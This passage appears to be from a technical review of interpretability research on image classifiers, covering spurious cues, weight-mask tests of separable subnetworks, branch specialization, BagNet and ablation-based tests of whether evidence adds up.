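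Kirichenko and colleagues also report that the logit for a complete image was close to the sum of the logits for the bird alone and the background alone. They infer that the network computes the two contributions almost independently and adds them in the last layer. Their plot supports the claim that the contributions add, but channels that respond to both the bird and the background could produce the same sums.

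The network benefited from earlier training on ImageNet. Without this pretraining, its accuracy in the worst group of the usual Waterbirds dataset was 6.9%, and retraining the last layer raised it only to 53.9%. A network trained only on ImageNet reached 88.7% with a new last layer. Much of what the Waterbirds network learned about birds in spite of the background may therefore have come from pretraining. But pretraining isn't always necessary. In a dataset of celebrity photographs where hair colour correlates with gender, retraining the last layer of a network that started from random weights raised worst-group accuracy from 39.8% to 85.0%.

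Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, reproduced the improvement on Waterbirds and tried the method on photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions had a coloured patch on the skin beside them, and none of the malignant ones did. Activation maps showed that some channels responded only to lesions, some only to patches, and some to a lesion when it was alone but to the patch when there was one. Retraining set 96% of the last layer's weights to zero, but the new layer kept some of these mixed channels, so changing its weights could not fully separate the two cues.

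Retraining may also have replaced one spurious cue with another. Le and colleagues had to paste patches into the malignant images, and the new layer may have learned to tell pasted patches from real ones. That could explain why, after retraining, accuracy was higher with a patch than without one for both malignant lesions (98.6% against 85.8%) and benign ones (95.8% against 77.7%).

Later work suggests that decoding from the last layer can understate what a network represents. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) found that earlier layers are often far more useful for classifying images unlike those in training.

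### When do networks learn both cues?

The strength of the correlation has the most direct experimental support. In the experiment with coloured digits, the original network's accuracy fell steadily as the share of images with an unusual colour shrank from 20% to 0.5%. These images correspond to the cars without visible wheels, because a network that relied on colour alone would misclassify them.

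The same reasoning may explain why the network trained on blends learned both cues even though they always agreed. In Allen-Zhu and Li's model, a feature is enough to classify every image in which it is strong. Real handwriting includes ambiguous digits, and a network has to memorise the random patterns one by one. Whichever cue the network learns first, there would still be many images that only the other cue helps it classify. In Hermann and Lampinen's images, by contrast, colour was perfectly decodable from the start, so a network could soon classify every training image by colour alone. Varying only the number of ambiguous digits could test this explanation.

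Theory and experiment both support the explanation that these networks rely on the cue that is easier to learn. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, for a simplified model of the data, that networks learn a frequent and strong spurious cue faster early in training, and finds that the logits the cue produces also converge much faster. By comparison, the digit and pattern skills developed at similar rates.

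The effect of training length is less clear. Hermann and Lampinen tracked their binary-string network during training on data where the easy cue matched the label 65% of the time and the hard cue 90%. The network learned the easy cue first, then relied on it less as it learned the hard one. Longer training can help here because relying on the easy cue continues to produce errors. When both cues are perfect, there are no such errors to correct, and Kirichenko and colleagues' networks still relied on the 0s and 1s after 500 passes through the training images. None of these experiments compared image classifiers that differed only in training length.

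The learning rate may also matter. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) attributes greater robustness to higher learning rates. But it studies cases where the harder cue is perfectly reliable and the easier one is not, so it does not show whether a higher learning rate would help a network learn both cues when both are perfectly reliable.

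## Can the two halves of a combined rule be separated inside a network?

When colour alone is enough to label every training image, training does little to make a network learn shape. When the correct label depends on two properties together, the network must use both. It could compute each property in its own component and then check that both are present, like the earlier car network that needs both wheels and windows. Or it could recognise only the combination, like a template. Neither design is additive, because the output depends on the pair, but the components of the first are still separable.

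In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick looked for *structural compositionality* in networks. A network has this property if it breaks a combined rule into parts and computes each part in a subnetwork that an experimenter can remove while leaving the other part largely intact.

### Finding the odd image out

Each puzzle has four images of simple shapes. Three follow a rule, and the network must pick the one that doesn't. In the Inside-Contact task, the three matching images each show one shape inside another and touching it. In the odd image, the shape is outside the other, doesn't touch it, or both. The Inside-Number and Number-Contact tasks replace one of these properties with the number of shapes in the image, and the required number changes from puzzle to puzzle.

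A convolutional network (ResNet-50 or the larger Wide ResNet-50) ending in two fully connected layers turns each image into a list of 128 numbers. The program compares the four lists and picks the image whose list is least similar to the others. Lepori and colleagues trained three networks of each type on each task, with different random starting weights. They also tried a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, but left it out of the analysis because it never reached 90% accuracy. Its best scores were 86% on Number-Contact and 54% or less on the other two tasks, compared with 25% for guessing.

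All but one of the convolutional networks scored above 99%. The exception, a ResNet-50, scored 75.9% on Inside-Contact, possibly because it learned only half of the rule. If the three kinds of odd image are equally common, a network that detects only "inside" would solve two thirds of the puzzles and get a quarter of the rest right by chance, for an expected accuracy of 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/4 = 75%.

### Learning which weights to keep

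The method comes from Csordás and colleagues, who argued that experimenters should examine weights because two computations can share a channel and still use different weights. For the "inside" half of Inside-Contact, it works as follows:

1. The experimenter trains the network on the joint rule and then freezes its weights w.
2. The experimenter gives each weight a mask value m of 0 or 1, and trains these values on puzzles about "inside" alone. Three images show one shape inside another and the fourth does not, while contact varies freely.
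3. The experimenter tests the resulting subnetwork on two sets of puzzles. All the matching images satisfy both halves of the rule. The odd image fails only "inside" in one set and only "contact" in the other.
4. The experimenter inverts the mask, which removes the subnetwork and keeps everything else, and repeats both tests on the remainder.

Mask training minimises

loss on "inside" puzzles(m · w) + λ · Σ m

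The second term charges a small price for every weight kept, so the mask should drop any weight that "inside" doesn't need.

Gradients can't adjust a value that jumps between 0 and 1. Lepori and colleagues therefore set each mask value to m = σ(βs), where σ is the sigmoid, s is a trainable number, and β rises to 200 during training. As β rises, m starts at an intermediate value and ends up close to 0 or 1. If s is 0.05, m is 0.51 when β is 1 and 0.99995 when β is 200. If s is −0.05, m goes from 0.49 to 0.00005.

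In most of the ResNet-50 experiments, the mask covered only the last one or two of the network's four stages and the final layers. The subnetwork and the remainder both kept all the earlier layers intact, so these experiments could separate the two halves of a rule only late in the network.

The table shows invented accuracies for a mask trained on "inside".

| Network | Subnetwork, "inside" test | Subnetwork, "contact" test | Remainder, "inside" test | Remainder, "contact" test |
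|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separable halves | 95% | 30% | 35% | 90% |
| Entangled halves | 60% | 60% | 40% | 40% |

If the halves are separable, the subnetwork scores 65 points higher on "inside" than on "contact", and the remainder scores 55 points lower on "inside" than on "contact". Both gaps are zero if the halves are entangled. Lepori and colleagues look for gaps in these two directions, which is a weaker standard than full separability. A remainder that scored 40% on "inside" and 60% on "contact" would also pass, even though removing the subnetwork had badly damaged performance on "contact".

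### Which halves came apart

The subnetworks did significantly better on their own half of the rule in every combination of architecture, task and half. The remainders gave more mixed results. The table shows where removing a subnetwork produced a gap that was significant at the 5% level. The last column compares the trained ResNet-50 networks to ones with random weights.

| Task | Half removed | ResNet-50 | Wide ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 differs from random |
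|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside-Contact | Inside | No | No | No |
| | Contact | No | Yes | No |
| Inside-Number | Inside | Yes | No | Yes |
| | Number | Yes | No | Yes |
| Number-Contact | Contact | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| | Number | No | No | No |

The separation was clearest for Inside-Number in ResNet-50, where removing the subnetwork for either half selectively damaged performance on that half. By this test, "contact" in Number-Contact was the only half that could be separated in both ResNet-50 and Wide ResNet-50, although Lepori and colleagues say that the Wide ResNet-50 results largely reproduce those for ResNet-50.

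Each combination was tested on only three networks, so a "no" is weak evidence that the halves are entangled. It is especially weak for Inside-Contact in ResNet-50, where only two networks had learned the task properly. The "yes" results also need some caution, because the analysis estimates uncertainty from differences between networks, and estimates from only three networks are often too small.

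In Number-Contact, Lepori and colleagues conclude that "contact" occupies a small, modular subnetwork while "number" is more diffuse. They got similar results after pruning the three ResNet-50 networks, which removes weights that aren't needed for the joint task. The removal results support the claim that "contact" is separable, but the subnetwork sizes don't support the claim that it is small. In two of the three ResNet-50 networks, the "contact" masks kept between 6 and 8.2 million weights, while the "number" masks kept fewer than 0.7 million. "Contact" was smaller only in the third network, at about 1 million weights against 1.8 million for "number".

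The failure to separate "number" has at least two possible explanations, both consistent with a gap near zero. The network may compute "number" in several places, so removing one subnetwork leaves the others working. Or the "number" subnetwork may contain weights that the network also uses to compute "contact", so removing it damages both.

Lepori and colleagues also measured how much the masks overlap in one ResNet-50 trained on Inside-Number. They divided the number of weights that the masks share by the number that at least one of them keeps. Three masks trained separately for "inside" overlapped by at least 0.96 in every layer. Three masks for "number" overlapped much less, by 0.13 to 0.52. The "inside" and "number" masks overlapped with each other by only 0.03 to 0.12 in the convolutional layers, and by 0.24 and 0.32 in the two final layers.

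The low overlap between the halves is weak evidence of separate modules, because unrelated masks would also overlap little. If one mask keeps a random 27% of the weights and another keeps a random 5%, roughly the sizes in this comparison, their expected overlap is 0.04. The overlap in the convolutional layers is close to this, so the two halves share about as many weights there as they would by chance.

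### Masks on random networks

Earlier work had shown that a mask can extract a well-performing subnetwork from a network with random weights, so Lepori and colleagues repeated their procedure on untrained ResNet-50 networks. The masks again produced subnetworks that solved one half of the rule better than the other. Keeping the subnetwork, the first half of the test, therefore can't establish that training created separate parts.

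Removing these subnetworks reduced accuracy to chance on both tests. To use invented accuracies like those in the table, a random network might score 95% and 30% with the subnetwork, and 25% on both tests with the remainder. The trained networks differed significantly from the random ones in both halves of Inside-Number and in the "contact" half of Number-Contact, but not in either half of Inside-Contact or in the "number" half of Number-Contact.

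The random-network control is easier to pass than it seems. A random network can't solve the puzzles even when intact, so it will almost certainly be at chance on both tests after part of it is removed. Comparing a trained network with it is therefore nearly the same as testing whether the trained network's gap differs from zero, and the same three cases fail both comparisons. The control shows the weakness of the subnetwork test, but it provides little evidence about what removal would do to a trained network with entangled halves.

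The search Lepori and colleagues used to choose their masks may also have favoured ones that look modular. For every network and half, they tried 24 combinations of learning rate, initial mask values and starting layer. Among the settings whose masks solved their own task, they kept those where removing the mask did the most selective damage on validation puzzles. They reused these settings for the random networks without searching again, so the control doesn't correct for any such bias.

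### Does the mask find a subnetwork or create one?

Mask training is a form of training, because although it cannot change the value of a weight, it can choose whether to keep or remove each of up to 28 million weights in one of these networks. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025), which applies masks to language tasks, defends the method on the grounds that the mask itself learns little of the task. That isn't always true, since in the random networks the mask must have done nearly all the learning.

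The puzzles used to train the "inside" mask also require the network to treat an image with one shape inside another but no contact as a match, although in the joint task that image was always the odd one out. The mask could achieve this by deleting an existing contact detector and keeping an existing inside detector, or by assembling a new inside detector from weights that used to recognise the combination. The network would do well on the subnetwork test either way.

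Removal is better evidence because the mask's loss doesn't measure how the rest of the network performs. If training the mask had created a new detector from weights that the network used for both properties, removing those weights should usually hurt performance on both. The selective damage in Inside-Number is hard to explain if the network had learned only the combination, though the search over settings makes this evidence less conclusive.

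An earlier result on ordinary image classifiers shows that masks can give misleading evidence. Csordás and colleagues trained masks on CIFAR-10 photographs with one class missing, and found that accuracy on that class fell sharply while the other nine classes lost little. When they left out "airplane", the network misclassified many airplanes as birds or ships, which often also have blue backgrounds. They concluded that convolutional networks depend on weights used for a single class. But when no training image is an airplane, the mask can lower its loss by suppressing the "airplane" logit, so it may have done this as well as removing weights used only for airplanes. They kept all the weights that the last layer normally used for the missing class, but the mask could still suppress its logit through earlier layers.

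A more demanding control keeps the trained network but scrambles the task. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) uses this control with a method that divides activations instead of weights. The method learns a linear map that rewrites a layer's activations as three blocks, one for each of the two functions and one for everything else. Setting a function's block to zero and mapping the result back to activations removes that function.

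Saha and colleagues tested the method on recurrent networks, which process a signal over time. Each network receives noisy evidence about motion and colour at once, and a third input specifies which to report. Removing the motion block lowered accuracy on motion from 87% to 51%, but accuracy on colour only from 87% to 84%. Removing the colour block lowered accuracy on colour to 56% and on motion to 85%. They summarise such results in a score that is zero when there is no selective damage. The learned maps scored 0.26, random maps that stretched the activations equally scored 0.0009, and maps learned from shuffled answers scored 0.01. The method's flexibility was therefore not enough to produce the separation. A similar control for weight masks would train them on arbitrary groupings of the images, using the same trained ResNet-50 and a full search over settings.

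In the same recurrent networks, choosing whole units did not separate motion from colour, and neither did rotating the activations. Only a map that could also stretch and skew the activations separated the two, so here too the answer depends on how the experimenter divides the network.

Saha and colleagues also studied ImageNet classifiers, using the same scenes rendered in many artistic styles. They looked for one block of activations in which images with the same content lie close together and another in which images with the same style do. In the style block of the convolutional network ConvNeXt Base, an image's nearest neighbours shared its style 15 times as often as in the content block. The ratio was 10 for VGG-19 but only 1.2 for ResNet-50 (a ratio of 1 means no separation). Building the blocks from whole channels worked poorly in all three networks. These tests don't show whether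 the classifiers use the two blocks separately, because Saha and colleagues did not remove either block.

The weak result for ResNet-50 doesn't contradict *Break It Down*. The puzzle networks had to respond to both halves of their rule, but classifying ImageNet images doesn't require reporting artistic style.

Training can also make the parts easier to separate. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, trained fully connected networks on five calculations at once: a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). They disabled one weight at a time, measured the change in each answer, and, for each calculation, kept the quarter of the weights in each layer with the largest effect. They did not train a mask, which would have left much more room to introduce a new solution.

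Without a penalty on the weights, these subnetworks only partly preserved their calculations. Adding a penalty proportional to the size of each weight made them smaller and more accurate. In the deepest hidden layer, a score for how concentrated each weight's importance was on one calculation rose from 0.28 to 0.88. A penalty on the squared weights, the usual form of weight decay, had a much smaller effect. Shi and colleagues could also reconnect some of the subnetworks to perform a combined calculation without retraining. They did not test convolutional networks, and Lepori and colleagues trained theirs without weight decay, so it is unclear whether such a penalty would make "number" easier to remove.

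Weight masks also require the experimenter to know the two halves in advance and have separate data for each, as does the Hessian method used on the digits and patterns. Csordás and colleagues found little reuse of subnetworks, so *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* (2026) still describes the combined evidence from their work and *Break It Down* as mixed.

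### When the architecture supplies the branches

The designers of some convolutional networks split a layer into separate paths called *branches*, groups of channels that can't exchange information until a later layer combines them. *Branch Specialization* (Voss et al., 2021) reports that related features tend to gather in the same branch, although nothing in the training requires it.

The oldest example is AlexNet, whose designers divided its first two layers between two graphics processors to speed up training. One branch learned black-and-white edge detectors and the other colour detectors. The same division appears when researchers retrain AlexNet, split the first layers of other architectures, or train on photographs of places instead of ImageNet.

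Many of InceptionV1's layers contain smaller branches. In one layer, all nine channels that distinguish colour from black and white are in a branch with 32 of the layer's 256 channels. In the next layer, all 30 curve-related channels are in a branch with 96 of 480. If features were assigned to channels at random, the probabilities of these groupings would be below 1 in 10⁸ and 1 in 10²⁰ respectively. Voss and colleagues chose these groups of features after looking at the network, so the evidence against chance is weaker than these probabilities suggest, but chance is still a very unlikely explanation.

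Filter size is a more serious alternative explanation. Both branches use 5 × 5 filters, while the neighbouring branches use smaller ones, and large filters may suit some features better. Voss and colleagues reply that the two layers contain similar features, yet one 5 × 5 branch specialises in colour and the other in curves, a difference that filter size alone doesn't explain.

They suggest a feedback loop. Once the first part of a branch has a few colour detectors, its later part can build more colour features from them, which makes further colour detectors in the first part more useful. They also looked for the same grouping in networks whose first two layers have no branches, using the sizes of the weights between those layers to find the main patterns in how channels connect. The strongest pattern separated colour from black and white, and the second seemed to separate fine from coarse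 detail. When they trained a small network with four branches in its first layer, the branches differed in both respects. This suggests that ordinary networks also tend to learn this grouping, and that branches make it visible.

The pattern is less clear in AlexNet's later layers, where Voss and colleagues saw only dozens of small clusters and could not rule out that they were reading patterns into noise. Their claim that curve branches are common in other networks is anecdotal, because they studied only one such branch closely.

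They also did not intervene on the branches, so later layers may still combine colour with other features before the logits, as with the snout detector. Branches would be convenient to patch because the architecture already separates them. Replacing the colour branch's activations with those from a grey copy of the same photograph would measure how much of colour's effect on the prediction passes through that branch.

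## Do image classifiers add up evidence from separate regions and channels?

The puzzle networks had to respond to two properties because the rule contained both. Photographs have no such rule, and experimenters rarely have separate data for every cue that could identify a car. In many experiments on ordinary classifiers, researchers therefore use a more neutral division, cutting the image into regions or the network into channels. They remove several pieces at once and compare the result with the sum of the effects of removing each piece alone. As with the wheels and windows, a difference means that the pieces interact.

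### A network that can only add

To find out how far addition alone can get, Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a classifier that cannot combine distant regions in any other way. BagNet, a variant of ResNet-50, processes each small square patch of a photograph separately. From each patch it computes a score for every class, and the logit for class k is the average of that class's scores over all N patches:

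z_k = [s_k(patch 1) + s_k(patch 2) + … + s_k(patch N)] / N

The formula ignores the arrangement of the patches, so BagNet can't check that a car's wheels are below its windows.

With patches of 33 × 33 pixels, BagNet ranked the correct class among its top five for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. With patches of 17 × 17 pixels, it did about as well as AlexNet. The larger patch covers about 2% of a standard 224 × 224 pixel image, and the smaller one about 0.6%. Top-five accuracy is a lenient measure, because a network that only narrows a dog down to a few similar breeds can still score well.

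If no BagNet patch overlaps both the wheels and the windows, covering the wheels changes the logits by the same amount whether or not the windows are visible, so the interaction between the two regions is exactly zero. Within a patch, however, BagNet is an ordinary convolutional network and may well require several features together, such as the rim and the tyre of a wheel. All patches also pass through the same filters, so evidence from the wheels and the windows may appear in the same channels at different positions. Activation patching would then separate the two cues by position but not by channel.

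BagNet shows that addition is enough for fairly accurate classification, but not that other networks work this way. Brendel and Bethge therefore compared it with three ordinary convolutional networks, VGG-16, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169. They report that these networks behave similarly to BagNet in the features they are sensitive to, the distribution of their errors, and the interactions between parts of an image. They conclude that deep networks improved on older classifiers that count local features mostly through better fine-tuning rather than a different strategy.

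The comparison of interactions is the most relevant. Masking two distant regions of a photograph must change BagNet's logits by the sum of the changes from masking each region alone, so this must be approximately true of any network that closely resembles BagNet. Similar errors are weaker evidence, since two networks can fail on the same photographs because those photographs are hard. Similarity is also a matter of degree, and a network could add up most of its evidence from local patches but still use the object's overall shape to decide close cases.

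### How many regions can a network lose?

Jiang, Khorram and Li (2024), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, measured how networks respond as more of an image is removed. They divided each image into a 7 × 7 grid of squares and blurred all but a few. A *minimal sufficient explanation* is a set of squares that gives the predicted class at least 90% of its full-image probability and contains no smaller set that does. A search found several such sets for most images. They then deleted squares from each set one at a time and counted the *sub-explanations*, the smaller sets that still gave at least 50% of the original probability.

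They call a network *compositional* if its confidence falls only gradually as squares disappear, and *disjunctive* if any of several small sets of squares is enough for a confident prediction. (In *Break It Down*, by contrast, a compositional system is one with discrete internal functions.) The table shows averages over 5,000 ImageNet images.

| Network | Type | Sufficient sets | Squares per set | Sub-explanations |
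|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | Older convolutional | 6.9 | 7.2 | 330 |
| ResNet-50 | Older convolutional | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ResNet-50-C2 | Same, with newer training methods | 11.0 | 5.9 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T | Convolutional, with design ideas from transformers | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T | Transformer | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S | Transformer | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S-distilled | Transformer trained to imitate a convolutional network | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |

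Jiang and colleagues classify the traditional convolutional networks and the distilled transformers as more disjunctive, and ConvNeXt and the non-distilled transformers as more compositional. They stress that these are trends across many images, and that any of the networks can behave either way on a given image.

To find the cause, they changed ConvNeXt's design step by step. Shrinking its filters to 3 × 3 reduced the number of sub-explanations from 5,360 to 3,090. They then changed the normalisation, which keeps activations in a stable range. ConvNeXt normally uses layer normalisation, which rescales all the channels together. Switching to batch normalisation, which rescales each channel separately and is common in older convolutional networks, reduced the number to 673. The same switch in a modified Swin-T reduced it from 4,276 to 943. Jiang and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation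 allows a few channels with large activations to dominate the prediction, and they found such channels in ConvNeXt's last block.

They describe compositional behaviour as similar to a sum, and disjunctive behaviour as similar to logical ANDs and ORs. But they measured probabilities, and even a network that adds logits perfectly can look more or less compositional depending on how much each square contributes. Suppose the "car" logit minus the logit of its only rival is −4 with every square blurred, and each of four squares adds 2. All four squares give a probability of 98%. Three give 88%, slightly less than nine tenths of that, and two give 50%, slightly more than half. The four squares are therefore a minimal sufficient explanation with ten sub-explanations: four sets of three and six pairs. Now suppose the difference starts at −12 and each square adds 4. All four squares again give 98%,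 but three give 50% and two give only 2%, which leaves four sub-explanations. Both networks are additive, yet the first appears much more compositional. Batch normalisation may likewise have increased each square's contribution without making the contributions less additive. Repeating the counts with logit differences could distinguish these possibilities.

The averages also don't describe typical images. A set of six squares has only 62 smaller non-empty subsets, so ten such sets have at most 620 in total. ConvNeXt-T's average of 5,360 must come from a minority of images with much larger sets, or from counting a subset again each time a different order of deletions leads to it.

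Jiang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that seems to contradict the idea that convolutional networks add up evidence from separate regions. When the experimenters removed half of the regions of each image at random, ResNet-50's accuracy fell to 0.1%, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes, while DeiT-S still classified 70% of the images correctly. An additive network should do better than guessing, because half of the evidence usually favours the same class as all of it. However, the gaps create sharp edges all over the picture, which may have added misleading evidence. BagNet might fail the same test, because many of its patches would contain part of a gap.

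The networks also relied on different regions. Jiang and colleagues used one network to rank an image's regions by importance, then revealed those regions to another network in that order. Regions chosen with the older convolutional networks worked well for all types of network, but regions chosen with ConvNeXt worked much less well for the older ones. Jiang and colleagues infer that the older networks use fewer features, probably a subset of those the newer networks use. This is consistent with the finding that training can stop once a network has learned the easiest cues.

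### An airliner beside a coffee mug

Even if the logits are sums of separate contributions, the evidence from one object may depend on what is next to it. *Teaching Compositionality to CNNs*, by Austin Stone and colleagues at the AI company Vicarious, tests this on the activations. They ran VGG on a computer-generated image of an airliner beside a coffee mug and on the airliner alone, then subtracted one set of activations from the other within the airliner's outline. If the representation of the airliner did not depend on the mug, the difference would be zero.

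In the published examples, the mug considerably changes the activations in the airliner's region. Vicarious' online article *Toward Learning a Compositional Visual Representation* (2017) animates the test by sliding the mug towards the airliner, and concludes that convolutional networks are "not inherently compositional".

That is a strong conclusion to draw from a few pictures without a measured rate. Some change is unavoidable, because a filter near the edge of the airliner also covers part of the mug. In deep layers, each activation depends on a large part of the image, so most of the airliner's activations depend on the mug too. In BagNet, only the scores of patches that overlap the mug could change. More importantly, a change in activations affects the prediction only if later layers respond to it. Activation patching could measure this effect by copying the activations in the airliner's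 region from the image without the mug into the run on the image with it, and recording the change in the "airliner" logit.

Stone and colleagues also trained networks to keep objects separate. One copy of the network receives the full scene, and another with the same weights receives a single object on a blank background. The training penalises the squared difference between their activations for that object. They tested this on MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs that often contain several objects. The table gives each network's mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for how well it ranks images that contain an object above those that don't. The comparison network trained on the same isolated objects but without the penalty.

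| Network | Objects in their original scene | Objects pasted into another scene | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the penalty | 0.660 | 0.256 | 39% |
| Best comparison network | 0.389 | 0.144 | 37% |

The penalty greatly improved recognition in both settings. But the network still lost about three fifths of its score when an object was pasted into another scene, almost the same proportion as without the penalty. Some of this loss may come from the pasting itself. Even so, Stone and colleagues' results give little evidence that making activations more independent made predictions proportionally less dependent on the scene.

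### One region's activations in a blank image

In a vision transformer, the activations at one position can draw on the entire image from the first layer, because an operation called attention lets every image patch take in information from every other. In *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching*, Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) measure a region's importance in such a network with an insertion patch. The base run uses a blank image and the source run uses the photograph. For one image patch at a time, they copy the photograph's activations for that patch and its immediate neighbours into the run on the blank image, and record the score for the class of interest.

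They do this in every layer in about the first two thirds of the network. They argue that in later layers, a patch's activations contain too much information from the background and other objects. Wang and Lu similarly found that in convolutional networks, a cue's influence spread to other positions in deeper layers.

Like any insertion patch, this method gives a high score to regions that duplicate one another's evidence. Deleting one region at a time would miss them. To check their rankings, Izadi and colleagues deleted or revealed parts of the image in order of importance. If a ranking is good, the class score falls quickly during deletion and rises quickly as parts are revealed. On a measure that combines the two, their method scored 30.8 on the transformer ViT-L/16, and the next-best method scored 22.8. Their method came first on three of the four transformers in their main test.

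A patch can score highly even if its pixels don't identify the object by themselves. BagNet's score for a patch depends only on that patch, but a transformer's activations for a car window may already include evidence from the wheels. The method therefore shows where the evidence is after several layers, which may not be where it came from. Inserting only the window's pixels into a blank image would show how much the rest of the photograph had contributed. The tests of the rankings don't establish additivity, since a method can rank patches correctly even if their scores don't add up.

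### Predicting ablations with a sum

Similar experiments on channels avoid the problem of gaps in the image. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, tested how well a simple sum predicts the effect of disabling many channels at once. For one photograph and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, their method, *component attribution*, works as follows:

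1. The experimenter picks a random 5% of the network's 22,720 filters, each of which produces one channel, and sets their weights to zero.
2. The experimenter runs the network on the photograph and records the margin, which is the logit for the correct class minus the highest logit for any other class.
3. The experimenter repeats this 100,000 times with different random sets of filters.
4. A linear regression finds the constant b and the weights w_i that best fit

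margin ≈ b + Σ w_i

where the sum runs over the filters left intact. Each w_i estimates how much filter i contributes to the margin on this photograph. If the contributions were perfectly additive, the equation would be exact.

Shah and colleagues tested the fitted equations on new random sets of filters. They also tested a simpler prediction, which adds up the effects of disabling each filter alone. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured margins. The researchers fitted the equations using the lower rate in each pair. In the transformer, the components are rows of weights instead of filters.

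| Network | Share ablated | Fitted equation | Sum of single ablations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 10% | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| | 15% | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 5% | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| | 10% | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 5% | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| | 10% | 0.58 | 0.39 |

The fitted equations are impressive for networks with so many non-linear steps, and Shah and colleagues consider them accurate. But ResNet-50's correlation of 0.65 means its equation accounts for only about 42% of the variation in the margin. Some of the rest may be estimation error, because the regression estimates 22,721 numbers from 100,000 measurements. The last column is more revealing, because if the filters' effects were additive, the sum of single ablations would predict every joint ablation perfectly. In ResNet-50, the sum predicts joint ablations poorly at 5% and hardly at all at 10%,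 so the effect of removing a filter depends heavily on which others are missing.

A good fit can also hide interactions, because a linear equation can approximate a non-linear rule over a narrow range. For example, two filters might together contribute 5 to the margin. The table shows each filter's fitted weight and the share of variation the equation explains when each random trial disables each filter with a probability of 5% or 50%.

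| Rule | Weight at 5% | Variation explained at 5% | Weight at 50% | Variation explained at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 2.5 | 100% | 2.5 | 100% |
| Both needed | 4.75 | 97% | 2.5 | 67% |
| Either suffices | 0.25 | 10% | 2.5 | 67% |

When both filters are needed, removing one lowers the score by 5 if the other is present, as it is in 95% of trials at the lower ablation rate. The regression therefore gives each filter a weight of 4.75 and appears nearly perfect. It predicts that removing both will lower the score by 9.5, but the true drop is 5. Only one trial in 400 removes both, so this error barely affects the fit. When either filter is enough, the regression predicts a drop of 0.5 for removing both, a tenth of the true drop. A linear fit is therefore evidence of additivity only near the ablation rate tested, and even there it can miss filters that work only together.

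Interactions between filters also do not imply interactions between cues. If an edge detector in an early layer feeds a wheel detector in a later one, removing both may do no more damage than removing either one alone. The two filters then interact strongly, even if the network adds up the evidence from the wheels and the windows.

### Removing a planted cue

Shah and colleagues also used their weights to choose which filters to disable. One of these experiments tests separability directly. They added a blue square to half of the airplane images in CIFAR-10 before training a ResNet-18, and the network learned to associate the square with airplanes. Adding the square to test images of all classes lowered the network's accuracy from 89% to 37%.

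They then compared the fitted weights for ten images with and without the square, and disabled the 25 filters that seemed most responsible for the difference. Accuracy on images with the square rose to 84%, while accuracy on images without it hardly changed. The correlation between the network's margins on the same images with and without the square rose from 0.41 to 0.92. The network had largely stopped responding to the square and could still use other cues, though the remaining gap suggests that the square still had a small effect.

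A plain blue square is probably easier to isolate than a wheel, because it looks the same in every image and the network doesn't need to detect it to recognize any animal or vehicle. Shah and colleagues tested a harder case, the Waterbirds dataset. Disabling 210 filters in a ResNet-50 raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 64% to 83%, without lowering average accuracy. This suggests that a fairly small set of filters carries much of the background's misleading influence. Those filters may also respond to birds, since disabling them could still help if they respond more to backgrounds.

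### When two ablations do more damage than their sum

In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) looked for interactions between units in a small fully connected network that recognises handwritten digits. The network had 20 units in its first hidden layer and 10 in its second. They disabled single units and pairs of units in the first layer, and compared how many digits the network then got wrong.

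For some pairs of units, disabling both did more damage than the sum of the damage from disabling each alone. The excess was largest for units 4 and 16. The network still classified more than half of the 6s correctly with either unit 12 or unit 19 disabled, but got them wrong with both disabled. Meyes and colleagues conclude that such units represent the same features redundantly. Some joint improvements also exceeded the sum of the separate ones. Disabling units 5 and 10 together increased the share of 5s that the network got right by 5.16 percentage points, while disabling them separately increased it by 3.14 and 0.45 points.

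These results would be stronger evidence of redundancy if they were measured in logits. Suppose that a digit has a margin of 4 and each of two units contributes 3. Removing either unit leaves a margin of 1 and a correct answer, while removing both leaves −2 and a wrong answer. Judged by accuracy, each unit alone appears to do nothing and the pair appears essential, even though their effects on the margin add up. Accuracy can suggest interactions that don't exist because it changes only when the margin crosses zero. Shah and colleagues measured margins, so the failure of single ablations to predict joint effects well in ResNet-50 is better evidence that joint effects differ from sums.

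Meyes and colleagues disabled groups of similar filters, instead of pairs, in the convolutional network VGG-19. Disabling 25% of the filters in one layer did hardly more damage than disabling 10%. They suggest that other filters or layers may duplicate what these filters represent. Another possible explanation is that the output depends very little on that layer's filters. To distinguish the two explanations, an experimenter would have to disable the suspected duplicates as well.

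### Groups of channels that act together

Testing every pair among thousands of channels takes too long, and the pairs may not be meaningful units. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) instead searched for groups of channels that often contribute to predictions together. They applied the method to ResNet-50 on 50,000 ImageNet photographs.

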